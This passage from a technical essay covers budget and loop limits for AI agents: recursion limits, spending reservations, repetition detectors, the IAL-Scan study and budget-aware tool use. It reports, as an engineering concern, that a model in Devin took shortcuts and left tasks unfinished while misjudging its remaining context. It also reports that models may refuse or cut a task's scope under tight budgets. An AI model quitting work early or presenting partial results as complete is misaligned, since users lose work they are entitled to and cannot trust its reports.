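As the first two rows show, a developer who moves an agent from JavaScript to Python and relies on the default gives it about 400 times as many steps. LangChain's *Graph API overview* gives a default of 25 super-steps for JavaScript. The Python default has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4, and was 10,000 for some versions before that. In the simple graph above, 25 super-steps are enough for 12 rounds of tool calls and an answer, and 10,007 are enough for 5,003 rounds and an answer. If each call to the model costs 15 cents, the JavaScript default stops a runaway agent after about $2, and the Python default after about $750.

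A high default can be useful because some agents work for a long time. *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, LangChain's help page for the error, usually attributes it to an infinite loop, such as two nodes that each lead to the other, but notes that complex graphs may also reach the limit naturally. For those graphs, it suggests a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example. Both cases produce the same error, so a developer has to look at the run to tell them apart. Raising the limit from 25 to 1,000 without checking may only let an infinite loop run for 40 times as many steps.

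Limits on super-steps or turns don't cap the amount of work done within each one. LangGraph's `Send` feature runs the same node once for each item in a list, in parallel and within one super-step. If an agent used it to assess 50 hotels with one model call each, it could make 50 calls in a single super-step. A graph that did this at every super-step would make 1,250 calls before the JavaScript default limit stopped it.

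### Time, tools and money

A slow tool can hold up a run for an hour within one round. A harness that checks the clock only between rounds can't interrupt the call, because the next check comes after the tool has returned. The developer therefore needs a timeout on each tool call as well as one on the whole run. The Python version of the OpenAI kit has timeouts for individual tools, which a developer can set to raise an exception. OpenAI's *Running agents* documents a cancellation signal for the whole run in the kit's JavaScript version, and a developer can connect this signal to a timer.

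An operation may still finish after the agent's call to it has timed out. Suppose the booking tool times out after 30 seconds and the hotel confirms the room after 31. The agent sees a failed call and tries again, so the user ends up with two rooms.

A quota for each tool could prevent the second booking. It is safest to keep the count in the code that executes the tool, because that code receives calls from the main agent and all its sub-agents. If each agent kept its own count, a main agent with four sub-agents could make five bookings under a quota of one. The quota also has to count attempts whose outcome is unknown. If it counted only confirmed bookings, the call that timed out would not count, and the retry would go ahead.

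OpenDev's design has two suitable places for such quotas. Bui describes hooks, which are user-supplied scripts that can block a tool call before it runs. A script could count earlier bookings and refuse a second one. OpenDev also gives each sub-agent a list of allowed tools and omits all others from the tool descriptions given to the model, which amounts to a quota of zero. Unlike the duplicate blocker that Chen and colleagues tested, omitting a tool can also save the computation spent generating calls that the harness would refuse.

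A model provider can enforce a spending cap from outside the agent's code. The cap covers every request made through the account, including those from parts of the program that the developer forgot to limit. However, a cap on a shared account can cut off other agents that are working normally, so it makes sense to give each agent, or at least each project, its own cap.

Two other billing features resemble a cap but don't stop spending. An alert sends a message when spending passes a threshold, but the agent keeps running. An agent that makes a 15-cent call every ten seconds spends $54 an hour, so if an alert goes out at 11 p.m. and nobody responds until 7 a.m., the agent spends another $432 in the meantime. The other feature is automatic top-up. A prepaid balance limits spending because requests fail once the money runs out, but automatic top-up removes that limit by buying more credit whenever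 the balance is low. The user then needs a separate monthly limit on top-ups, or only the credit card's limit remains.

A limit is hard only if the agent cannot change it, wherever it is stored. LangGraph for Python, for example, takes its default limit from an environment variable if the developer has set one. This is harmless as long as the agent cannot access the program's startup settings.

### How parallel calls overshoot a ceiling

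A spending limit is harder to enforce than a limit on rounds, because the price of a call depends on how much the model writes. A simple harness adds each call's price to the total after the call finishes and starts a new call whenever the total is below the limit, so the last call can take the total over it.

Suppose the ceiling is $10 and the agent has spent $9.99. It now asks for 20 calls in parallel, each of which can cost up to $0.50. All 20 checks find a total of $9.99, so all 20 calls start. The total can then reach

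$$\$9.99 + 20 \times \$0.50 = \$19.99,$$

almost twice the ceiling. In general, if $B$ is the ceiling, $m$ the number of calls that can run at once and $c$ the highest price of a call, spending can come arbitrarily close to $B + mc$. With one call at a time the overshoot is at most $c$, which is why Avilla's agent stopped at twelve cents under a ten-cent cap. More frequent checks would not help, because each of the 20 checks was correct at the moment it ran.

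The solution is to reserve the money before the call:

```
before a call:
    as one operation:
        if spent + reserved + max_price > ceiling:
            refuse the call
        reserved = reserved + max_price

after the call:
    as one operation:
        reserved = reserved - max_price
        spent    = spent + actual_price
```

With $9.99 spent, the harness refuses all 20 calls, since reserving money for even one would bring the total to $10.49, above the ceiling. If only $5 had been spent, ten calls could start, and the eleventh would have to wait until one of them finished and released what it didn't use. The check and the reservation must happen as one operation. Otherwise, all 20 calls could pass the check before any of them reserved money, and together they could exceed the ceiling.

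To reserve the right amount, the harness needs an upper bound on the price. It can count the input tokens $n_{\text{in}}$ before sending them, and it can set a maximum $n_{\text{max}}$ for the output. With prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token, the bound is

$$c = p_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\, n_{\text{max}}.$$

At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call with 40,000 tokens of history and at most 12,000 tokens of output can cost up to $0.20 + $0.30 = $0.50. If the call also uses a paid tool, the bound must include the tool's fee.

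Reservations tie up money that most calls don't spend. If a typical call costs five cents but reserves fifty, the agent can never have more than 20 calls in progress under a $10 ceiling, and it has to stop when less than $0.50 is left, even though that could pay for several typical calls. Lowering the maximum output from 12,000 tokens to 4,000 cuts the reservation in this example to $0.30. If a connection breaks during a call, the harness should keep the reservation until it is clear what the provider charged.

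The user's money needs the same protection. Suppose the user has allowed £600 for the three nights, and two sub-agents search different neighbourhoods at the same time. Each finds a room for £555, checks that nothing has been spent, and books it. The user pays £1,110, though neither sub-agent broke the rule as written. If the first sub-agent had reserved £555 of the budget, the reservation would have blocked the second.

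### What happens when a run reaches its limit

Both LangGraph and the OpenAI kit raise an error when a run reaches its limit. The error makes it clear to the developer that the run did not finish, but the user can lose twenty minutes of useful research. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, nirgi asked how to stop an agent before the recursion limit because, as far as nirgi could tell, the error left the caller without the partial results. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the same loss. The developer caught the exception and tried one more round of tool calls, but this raised the exception again.

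Both complaints come from individual users, and the frameworks do have ways around the problem. In the JavaScript version of the OpenAI kit, the error can include the state of the run, from which a developer may be able to recover the work. In the Python version, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a developer can register a handler for the turn limit that returns a prepared answer instead of raising the exception. The example answer contains none of the agent's findings: "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request."

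A more useful ending makes the agent answer from what it already has. The harness keeps the last round for this purpose and takes the tools away:

```
for round = 1 to 20:
    if round == 20:
        append "Answer now from what you have found." to history
        return model(history, tools = none)
    ...                                          # an ordinary round
```

Without tools, the model can't start another search, so the round has to end in a message. LangGraph supports a similar arrangement. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows a counter of remaining steps, which the graph can check to stop before the limit and return its state. The ReAct experiments used an early form of this, falling back on an answer from reasoning alone after five or seven steps.

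The value of a ceiling depends heavily on how the run ends when the agent reaches it. The earlier calculation, in which a good searcher limited to ten searches lost less than one point, assumed that the agent takes the best hotel it has seen. If the run ends in an error instead, the user pays for ten searches and gets no hotel. If the model is forced to answer, it may present an interrupted comparison as a complete one. The harness can guard against this by adding its own line, such as "stopped after 3 of 12 hotels", whether or not the model mentions the interruption. A forced answer should probably recommend a hotel rather than book it, because the agent had not finished checking.

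The harness can also hand the run over to a person. *Running agents*, a page on OpenAI's developer site, separates failures, which include reaching the turn limit, from expected pauses, in which the run waits for someone's approval and later resumes from the same state. A developer could treat a spent budget as a pause of this kind. The user would see the agent's findings, the cost so far and the proposed extra spending. This preserves the work and lets the person paying decide whether to continue, but someone has to be available. A run that reaches its limit at midnight waits until morning, when the room the agent was trying to book may be gone. If the user approves every extension without reading it, the budget notifies them of spending but no longer limits it.

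Any of these endings can come at a bad moment. According to OpenAI's Python documentation, the harness calls the model, runs the tool calls in its reply, and then starts the next turn unless that would exceed the limit. So the tool calls of the last permitted turn still run, but the model never reads their results. If the agent calls the booking tool in that turn, the user gets an error message even though the hotel has received the booking, and may well book a second room.

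Restarting the run can repeat actions the agent has already taken. LangGraph can save a run's state between super-steps, but not in the middle of a node, so after an interruption or a retry the node starts again from its first line. If a node books a room and then fails to email the user, a retry books a second room.

LangChain advises developers to make such repeats harmless. The most general way is to use an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness sends with a request and repeats with every retry. A booking service that supports such keys recognises the second request as a copy and returns the original confirmation. If the service doesn't support them, the agent can look up existing reservations before it books. Developers can also wrap the booking in what LangGraph calls a task, whose stored result survives a restart, so that only the email runs again. A task that broke off halfway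 has no stored result, so it still needs a key or a look-up.

Changes on the agent's own machine can sometimes be undone. OpenDev, for example, keeps a log of file changes from which it can restore earlier versions. But an agent can't take back a message that someone has read or undo a non-refundable room booking. Before a step like these, the harness should check whether enough rounds and money remain to finish the job, including the round in which the model reads the confirmation. If not, it is better to end the run before taking the step.

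### Detectors for repeated steps

With a limit of 200 rounds, a stuck agent can waste all 200. A repetition detector is meant to stop it sooner by counting identical steps instead of all steps. The harness computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from each tool call's name and arguments and compares it with those of recent calls. If the same fingerprint appears too often, the harness warns the model, refuses the call or ends the run. OpenDev acts within three repeats. OpenHands, another open-source programming agent, uses a threshold of four identical results.

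The agent that counted server clusters made the same search three times and got `3,0` each time. A detector with a threshold of three would have responded at the third call, and one with a threshold of four would not have responded at all. But if a reservation's status is "pending" for four checks and "confirmed" on the fifth, even a threshold of four is too low, because it stops the agent one check before the confirmation. No single threshold suits both runs, so a harness could use a low one for tools that should give the same answer every time, and a high one or a minimum waiting time between calls for tools that report on something that changes.

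The detector's memory matters as well. Imagine that it keeps the last 20 calls and responds when a fingerprint appears three times among them. An agent that alternates between two searches triggers it at the fifth call. If the agent goes round in a cycle of $p$ different calls, the first of them appears for the third time at call $2p + 1$, so the detector catches the cycle only if

$$2p + 1 \le 20,$$

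which means cycles of up to nine calls. An agent that checks the same ten hotels over and over makes every call exactly twice within the last 20 and can continue indefinitely. A rule that requires identical calls in a row would miss even the agent that alternates between two.

A longer memory fixes this gap but flags more legitimate repeats, such as a test that a programming agent reruns after each change. Comparing results as well as calls helps, because the test output usually changes as the program does. Like the DeLoop rule, these detectors miss rephrased queries and needless new searches, so they still need to be combined with a limit on rounds or spending. A warning alone may achieve little, as the duplicate blocker showed, so a harness that warns first should end the run if the agent carries on.

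### Loops that a limit does not cover

A program can contain a sensible limit and still have an unbounded path, because the limit sits somewhere else. Hou and colleagues call the resulting failures infinite agentic loops. The web search in Bisheng is an example. In simplified form, its code looks like this:

```
finish_reason = none
while finish_reason is none or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    result = model(messages)
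    finish_reason = result.finish_reason
    for call in result.tool_calls:
        if call is a web search:
            append result and a tool message to messages
        else:
            break                         # leaves only the inner loop
return result
```

Only the model's output can end this cycle, since the `break` exits only the inner loop. If the model calls some other tool, the program appends nothing, `finish_reason` is still "tool_calls", and the model receives the same messages again. Its output may differ the second time, but not because of any new information.

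This code runs inside a wrapper for the model, so the rest of the program treats the entire cycle as one model call. A turn limit in the surrounding harness would count one turn, however many searches ran, and a repetition detector there couldn't detect repeated searches. The method that leads to this loop has an outer wrapper with "limit_check" in its name, but whatever that wrapper checks, it surrounds the whole cycle and doesn't cap the rounds inside.

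Hou and colleagues found a similar loop in an assistant from NVIDIA's blueprint collection. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, with no maximum number of attempts. In a third project, LiteRAG, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until the program can parse the reply. The code discards parsing errors without counting them, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake will keep getting the same request. If a function like these ran as a LangGraph node, all its retries would happen within one super-step, so the recursion limit would not stop them.

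To search for such paths on a large scale, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that analyses the source code of an agent without running it. It works in several stages:

1. It translates each project into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, growing histories and limits. This description also covers connections that exist only through a framework, such as a tool that the code registers in one file and the framework calls later.
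2. It joins these elements into a graph and looks for cycles that an agent can reach and that repeat something costly or make the history grow.
3. For each cycle, it identifies what decides whether another round starts, such as the model's output, a tool's result or an error, and then checks whether a limit applies to that cycle. A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can start that agent again and again.
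4. A language model, GPT-5.5, reads the relevant code for ambiguous cases and can dismiss false alarms, but only for reasons that the code supports.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects with 33 million lines of Python. The analysis produced 340 candidates, and the language model dismissed all but 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently, agreed on 94.6% of them and settled the others by discussion. They confirmed 68 unbounded paths in 47 projects.

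| Type of unbounded path | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between several agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent as input | 7 |
| Runs, delegation or evaluation that start an agent again | 5 |

The largest group is retries, which developers usually add to make a program more reliable. They are easy to overlook because they run only when something fails. In 65 of the 68 cases, Hou and colleagues judged that the path could run up the bill for model calls, and in 19 it could also fill the model's context.

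The study's figures, 47 out of 6,549 (0.7%), can't be used to estimate the share of agents with this fault. The projects are not a random sample of agents in use. They are public, written in Python, built on one of eight frameworks, and have at least one star on GitHub, the site that hosts them. Private products, which may have more careful limits or none at all, are missing. Hou and colleagues didn't review the whole collection by hand, so the number of unbounded paths that IAL-Scan missed is unknown. IAL-Scan also treats a framework's default limit as an effective one, so it classes a graph that can run for 10,007 super-steps as safe, even though such a run could be expensive.

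The figure could also mislead in the other direction. A confirmed case is a path in the code with no strong limit. The researchers confirmed these cases by reading the code and didn't show that the agent had ever run away. How often an unbounded path leads to a runaway depends on the model, the requests and the state of the services the agent calls, none of which is visible in the source code.

Developers could ask a coding agent to check their own code. Given three minutes per project, Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed cases in 264 of the projects, but it also raised many false alarms and failed to finish in 75 projects. A language model that read the files one at a time found only 23. This may be because the loop, the model call and the missing limit are often in different places. The comparison somewhat favours IAL-Scan, because all the confirmed cases came from its own reports and the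 other methods had tight limits on time and input.

A developer can also make the limit depend less on where the loop occurs by sending every model request through one function, which counts the requests in each run and refuses any above a maximum. A cycle like Bisheng's then uses up one unit per search, even though the outer harness registers only a single call. Every request must carry the run's identifier, including those from sub-agents and retries, because a retry with a new identifier starts with a new allowance.

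## Telling the agent its budget

A harness can stop an agent after ten searches whether or not the agent knows about the limit. Telling the agent helps only if it can use the information to act better, such as by avoiding a risky option when it has one search left or saving a round for its answer.

Language models seem to use information about their budget when they have to make the most of that budget, but the results are much weaker when they have to use less of it.

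### A count after every tool result

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that answer questions with two tools, one that searches the web and one that reads a page. Each tool $i$ has a budget $b_i$, the largest number of calls the agent may make to it per question. Let $c_i(x;\pi)$ be the number of calls that agent $\pi$ makes on question $x$, $\hat{y}_\pi(x)$ its answer and $y(x)$ the correct answer. The aim is

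$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_\pi(x) = y(x)\}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x;\pi) \le b_i \text{ for every } i \text{ and } x.$$

This objective gives no credit for unused calls. An agent that needs three searches scores the same as one that needs a hundred, as long as both stay within the budget. Liu and colleagues therefore measure cost separately, with a formula that combines tokens and tools:

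$$C(x;\pi) = C_{\text{token}}(x;\pi) + \sum_i c_i(x;\pi)\,P_i.$$

$C_{\text{token}}$ is the cost of the model's tokens, and $P_i$ is the price of one call to tool $i$, which is 0.1 cents for both tools. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 15.6 calls and 9.9 cents per question. The calls cost about 1.6 cents, and the rest paid for the tokens the model read and wrote.

Their Budget Tracker is a piece of text that the harness adds to the history after every tool result. It states how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain. The instructions at the start of the run also tell the agent how to behave at each level:

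| Budget left | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Send three to five varied queries at once and read up to two or three pages |
| 30–70% | Send two or three precise queries and read one or two pages |
| 10–30% | Send one focused query and read at most one page |
| Under 10% | Make one last call only if it is essential, and answer "None" if still uncertain |

The harness also enforces the budget, so Budget Tracker is a visible budget with a ceiling behind it.

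### Better use of the same allowance

The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, Budget Tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Liu and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and added a Chinese version of BrowseComp and a set of difficult academic questions. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Several of these gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the consistent improvement is more convincing than any single gain. All three models date from 2025, and the Gemini models were allowed little or no reasoning before each step.

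Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp at different budgets show what the agent does with its allowance:

| Agent | Budget per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

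With ten calls per tool, the agent with the tracker matched the accuracy of the agent without it at a hundred calls per tool, and cost 31.3% less. The saving comes from setting a lower limit without losing accuracy. When both agents had ten calls per tool, the tracker raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents.

Without the tracker, the agent made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100, and it never reached the limit of 100. It answered only about one question in eight correctly, so it was usually stopping too early. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent either accepting an answer that seemed sufficient or getting stuck, unaware that it had calls left. Raising the limit can't help an agent that stops this early, but with the tracker, accuracy continued to rise at larger budgets.

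At a budget of ten, the tracker barely changed the number of searches but raised the number of pages read by about 80%. A search result shows only a snippet of each page, so reading more pages probably explains much of the improvement. It is less clear whether the count itself caused the extra reading, because the advice in the prompt also tells the agent how many pages to read. Liu and colleagues compared agents that had both the count and the advice with agents that had neither. Testing an agent with only the advice would show how much each contributes.

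Programming produced a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, with a limit on commands per task:

| Limit on calls | Solved without tracker | Solved with tracker | Average calls, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 and 45.7 |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 and 55.1 |

This agent had the opposite problem to the search agent. It averaged 46 calls under a limit of 50, so the harness must have cut off many runs before the agent finished. Knowing the limit presumably helped it complete a repair in time, but didn't make it use fewer calls.

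On simulated customer service for a shop, the tracker did reduce the number of calls. With a limit of ten, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 6.29 to 5.38 calls, while its success rate rose from 47.8% to 55.5%. With higher limits, the agent with the tracker solved 28.9% of tasks in all four attempts when the limit was 30 and 36.0% when it was 50. This difference of eight out of 114 tasks may well be chance, because the agent averaged fewer than seven calls in both cases, so it would usually have had over 70% of its budget left and received the same advice.

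### Continue, change direction or stop

A count shows the agent how much of its budget is left, but the agent still has to decide whether to use it on its current line of search. Liu and colleagues built a second system, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), to guide that decision.

BATS first sorts the clues in a question into those that can produce candidates and those that can only confirm one. For the hotel, "near the meeting" produces a list of candidates, while "quiet back rooms" is better for checking them. The agent keeps a plan in the form of a branching checklist, in which failed steps stay visible so that it doesn't repeat them. When it proposes an answer, a separate call to the model checks the answer against each condition and returns one of three verdicts:

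```
while every tool has calls left:
    show the model its used and remaining calls
    the model updates its plan, then calls a tool or proposes an answer
    if it proposes an answer:
        verdict = check(answer, question, history, remaining calls)
        if verdict is SUCCESS:   store the answer, start a new attempt
        if verdict is CONTINUE:  keep working on the same path
        if verdict is PIVOT:     summarise, drop the path, start again
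return the best stored answer, or the last proposal if none passed
```

The budget affects the choice between continuing and pivoting. Suppose the agent proposes a hotel that meets every condition, except that it can't confirm the hotel is quiet because no review mentions noise. If plenty of calls remain, the check should return CONTINUE so the agent can look for more reviews. It should return PIVOT if a review contradicts the claim that the hotel is quiet, if repeated searches have failed, or if too few calls remain to complete the current plan.

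With 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp to 24.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 19.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.3%. Liu and colleagues cite 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for this kind of work.

Separate tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that about two points of its 12-point gain come from Budget Tracker alone, about four from adding planning and checking, and the remaining six from starting new attempts after an answer has passed the check. If the run instead ends at the first answer that passes, accuracy is 18.7%.

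In its full form, BATS therefore keeps going after it finds a satisfactory answer, until one of the budgets runs out. A language model then picks the best answer. This costs about $1.10 per question, with 87 searches and 14 page reads, which is roughly eleven times as much as the basic agent costs with the same budget. That may be worthwhile for an important question, but it would be excessive for a minor one, such as which of two adequate hotels to book.

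Basic agents can also use up a large budget by attempting each question several times and taking the most common answer. BATS was more accurate than this method for the same number of calls. On the Chinese test, the version of BATS that stops at the first accepted answer exceeded 37% accuracy at about $0.23 per question, while repeated attempts with a vote cost more than twice as much for a similar result.

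### Asking an agent to hold back

An agent that handles many requests from one allowance has to skip the search on some questions so that it can search for others. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They gave either a web search tool or a calculator to six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Each model answered every question under three conditions, in which it never used the tool, always used it, or decided for itself. Let $s_0(x)$ be the score on question $x$ without the tool and $s_1(x)$ the score with it. The value of the call is

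$$\Delta(x) = s_1(x) - s_0(x).$$

The model needs help if $s_0(x)$ falls below an acceptable level, but a tool call can still be useless or harmful. For example, one model described the colour well when asked about "Sky Blue". After a search, it described Coventry City Football Club instead, and its factual accuracy score fell from 1 to 0.58.

If the budget allows $K$ calls, the best allocation is to use them on the $K$ questions with the largest positive $\Delta$. Suppose four questions have $\Delta$ values of 0.5, −0.4, 0 and 0.2, and the budget allows two calls. Using them on the first and last questions gains 0.7. A model that calls the tool every time uses up its budget on the first two questions and gains only 0.1.

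In one of the tasks, models had to describe 500 people, products and other things that users had asked a chatbot about. The table shows average scores for factual accuracy, with the share of questions searched in brackets:

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
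| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

The oracle in the last column searches only when searching raised the score. This requires knowing both results in advance, so no real agent could match it. Chance also inflates the oracle's score, because taking the better of two noisy scores raises the average even if searching makes no real difference. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran with some randomness in its answers. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 may therefore come from chance rather than bad decisions.

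To test whether models respond to a budget, Wu and colleagues told them they had $10,000 for 500 questions and gave the price of each search call. At $50 a call, for instance, the money would pay for 200 calls. The prompt also stated how many questions the model had answered and how many calls it had made. One version added the number of calls remaining, while the other left the model to calculate it.

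Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept to it most closely, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama3.2-3B and Mistral hardly responded to the price. Every model failed to control how many calls it made when it wasn't told how many remained. Models also chose badly which questions to search, and their choices moved further from the best allocation as the number of permitted calls grew.

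In this experiment, Wu and colleagues let a model continue after it had spent its budget. They recorded all its calls but counted only the gains from those the budget would have covered. By their formula, the stated number of remaining calls would turn negative once a model had overspent.

### An estimator of when the tool is needed

Wu and colleagues then based the decision on the model's hidden states instead of its written output. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent the text it is processing. They can contain information about whether the model knows an answer, even when what the model says about this is wrong. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the question, whether the model would need help. They took the training labels from the model's scores without the tool and left the model itself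 unchanged.

The estimator ranks all questions by predicted need and gives the tool to those at the top, up to the budget. When 40% of the descriptions could have a search, it raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Llama's from 0.64 to 0.67. The estimator has an advantage in this comparison because it sees the whole set before it allocates any calls, while the model receives the questions one at a time and only its first calls count. An assistant that can't see the day's requests in advance would have to set a threshold instead, and might save searches for difficult questions that never arrive.

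Need is also an imperfect guide to where a tool will help. Mistral solved 52% of a set of hard arithmetic problems without a calculator but only 28% when it had to use one. On those problems, using the estimator under a 40% budget lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43, because the estimator sent it to a tool it used badly. Wu and colleagues also trained estimators of $\Delta$ itself, but these were less reliable. Predicting whether a search will help requires some idea of what it will return, which the question alone may not reveal. The method also requires access to hidden states, so Wu and colleagues could not apply it to GPT-5.5.

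### Why the two results differ

Liu and colleagues gave agents a budget of calls for a single question and wanted the best answer within it. Every call could contribute to that answer, and an agent lost nothing by using its last one. Wu and colleagues asked models to give up a call that might help now so that they could use it on a later question they couldn't see. To do that, a model has to compare the two questions, but the prompt shows only the current one and some totals.

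Enforcement differed too. An agent with Budget Tracker couldn't exceed its budget, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether it would have stayed within it voluntarily. In Wu and colleagues' test, compliance was entirely up to the model. The findings are therefore compatible, since a count can help an agent plan within an enforced limit without being a substitute for one.

If a hotel agent is allowed ten searches, the harness should enforce that limit and tell the agent how many remain. If a travel company has 200 paid searches for 500 customers, it shouldn't expect the agent to ration them just because it has been told the balance. The company could give each customer a small quota, or use an estimator to decide who gets a search. The models in both studies may also be worse at rationing searches than newer ones, though GPT-5.5's unnecessary and missed searches suggest that general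 ability alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Finishing early because little seems to be left

Telling an agent that its budget is running low can make it stop too soon. The clearest reports concern the space left in a model's context rather than a budget set by a user. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model kept track of how full its context was while running Devin, the company's programming agent. When it estimated that it was near the limit, it summarised its progress and became more decisive, which could be useful. But it also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished, sometimes with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated the remaining space, giving precise but wrong figures.

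Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name is no evidence that the model felt anything. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent it, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end. Cognition also switched on a version of the model with room for a million tokens but capped use at 200,000. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of space and stopped taking the shortcuts.

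This trick causes a problem if the run ends at the real limit. An agent that expects to have 800,000 more tokens has no reason to start its final answer, so the harness may cut it off in the middle of a step. The trick makes more sense when the harness compresses the history at the real limit and lets the run continue.

Compression didn't always solve the problem. In a description of harnesses for long tasks, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 still finished early after its history had been summarised. Its engineers instead cleared the context and started a new agent with a structured note about the work so far and the next steps. The new agent therefore depended on the note being complete. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this episode to warn that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve. Neither company published figures on how often tasks ended early, so the size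 of the effect is unknown.

Training may have contributed to the behaviour. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tools in parallel when its context was fairly empty and fewer near the limit, and suspected that training had taught it to anticipate how much text a tool would return. A developer could also train an agent to economise directly, by subtracting a charge from its reward:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \lambda\,C.$$

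Here $C$ is the cost of the run from the formula above, and $\lambda$ is the amount of accuracy that a unit of money is worth. If another search costs 1 cent and $\lambda$ is 0.02 for each cent spent, the search is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than two percentage points. This is Weitzman's comparison of gain and cost, written as a reward.

$\lambda$ is hard to choose. If it is too high, the agent can do best by answering at once, much like the DeLoop agent that learned to give up early. A single fixed value also teaches the agent only one general level of restraint. Training it to respond to a stated budget would have to include tasks with many different budgets and reward good results within each one.

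### Token budgets and effort settings

Developers can give some models a token budget without writing their own tracker. Anthropic's task budgets show Claude a running countdown, and one version of Anthropic's documentation lists them as in beta for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns that a budget clearly too small for the task can make the model refuse the task, sharply reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. Its example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the minimum the service accepts, for several hours of programming. A developer who sees unexpected refusals should raise the budget before changing other settings.

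Stopping early may be the right response when the budget is too small for the task. If a user allows enough tokens to compare three hotels, an agent that compares three and says so has done better than one that starts on fifty. Stopping early is a fault when the budget was large enough to finish, or when the agent presents the partial result as complete.

The countdown is also a poor measure of cost, because it counts the model's output and each new tool result only once, although the model processes the whole history again in every round. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks some code for security problems. It uses 5,000 tokens in the first round, 6,800 in the second and 7,200 in the third, leaving 81,000. In a longer run, the gap between the tokens counted and the tokens processed grows, so a spending limit still has to use the provider's prices.

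A mistake in the harness can give the model a false countdown. If the harness compresses the history, the server has no record of the tokens the agent has already used, so the harness must send it the remaining budget. Otherwise the countdown restarts from the full budget. But if the harness resends the full history and also subtracts past use itself, the countdown falls too fast and the agent finishes early. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget large enough for 99% of them.

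Effort settings, by contrast, don't specify a total for the run. Docker's software for building agents has effort levels for Claude from "low" to "max". Older models such as Sonnet 4.5 take a number of thinking tokens instead. If a developer gives such a number to a newer model that supports only adaptive thinking, the software switches to the adaptive setting and logs a warning. A token limit set for an older model may therefore stop applying after an upgrade.

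Sun and colleagues found that less reasoning doesn't guarantee a shorter run either. A developer who wants the hotel agent to stop after ten searches has to limit the number of searches directly, and can then use the effort setting to adjust how carefully the agent compares what it finds.

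## Checking plans against limits before acting

Suppose a user gives an agent £600 for a trip that needs a train ticket and three nights in a hotel. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for £220, then finds that the cheapest suitable hotel costs £450 for the three nights. Each purchase is under £600, but together they come to £670, so the budget ceiling blocks the hotel booking. The ceiling has worked as intended, but the user now has a non-refundable ticket and nowhere to stay. A slower train at £90 would have left enough for the hotel.

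A ceiling only checks the next call against the money left. To save this trip, the harness needed to estimate the whole plan's cost before the agent bought the ticket, and block the purchase if the total was too high. This kind of limit is called a planner constraint, a condition that a plan or step must meet before the agent may carry it out.

### Pricing the rest of the plan

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, built a system called INTENT that makes such an estimate for agents that pay for each tool call. Let $J$ be a score between 0 and 1 for the agent's answer, $c_t$ the price of call $t$ and $B$ the budget. The agent's reward is

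$$R = J \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big\{\sum_t c_t \le B\Big\}.$$

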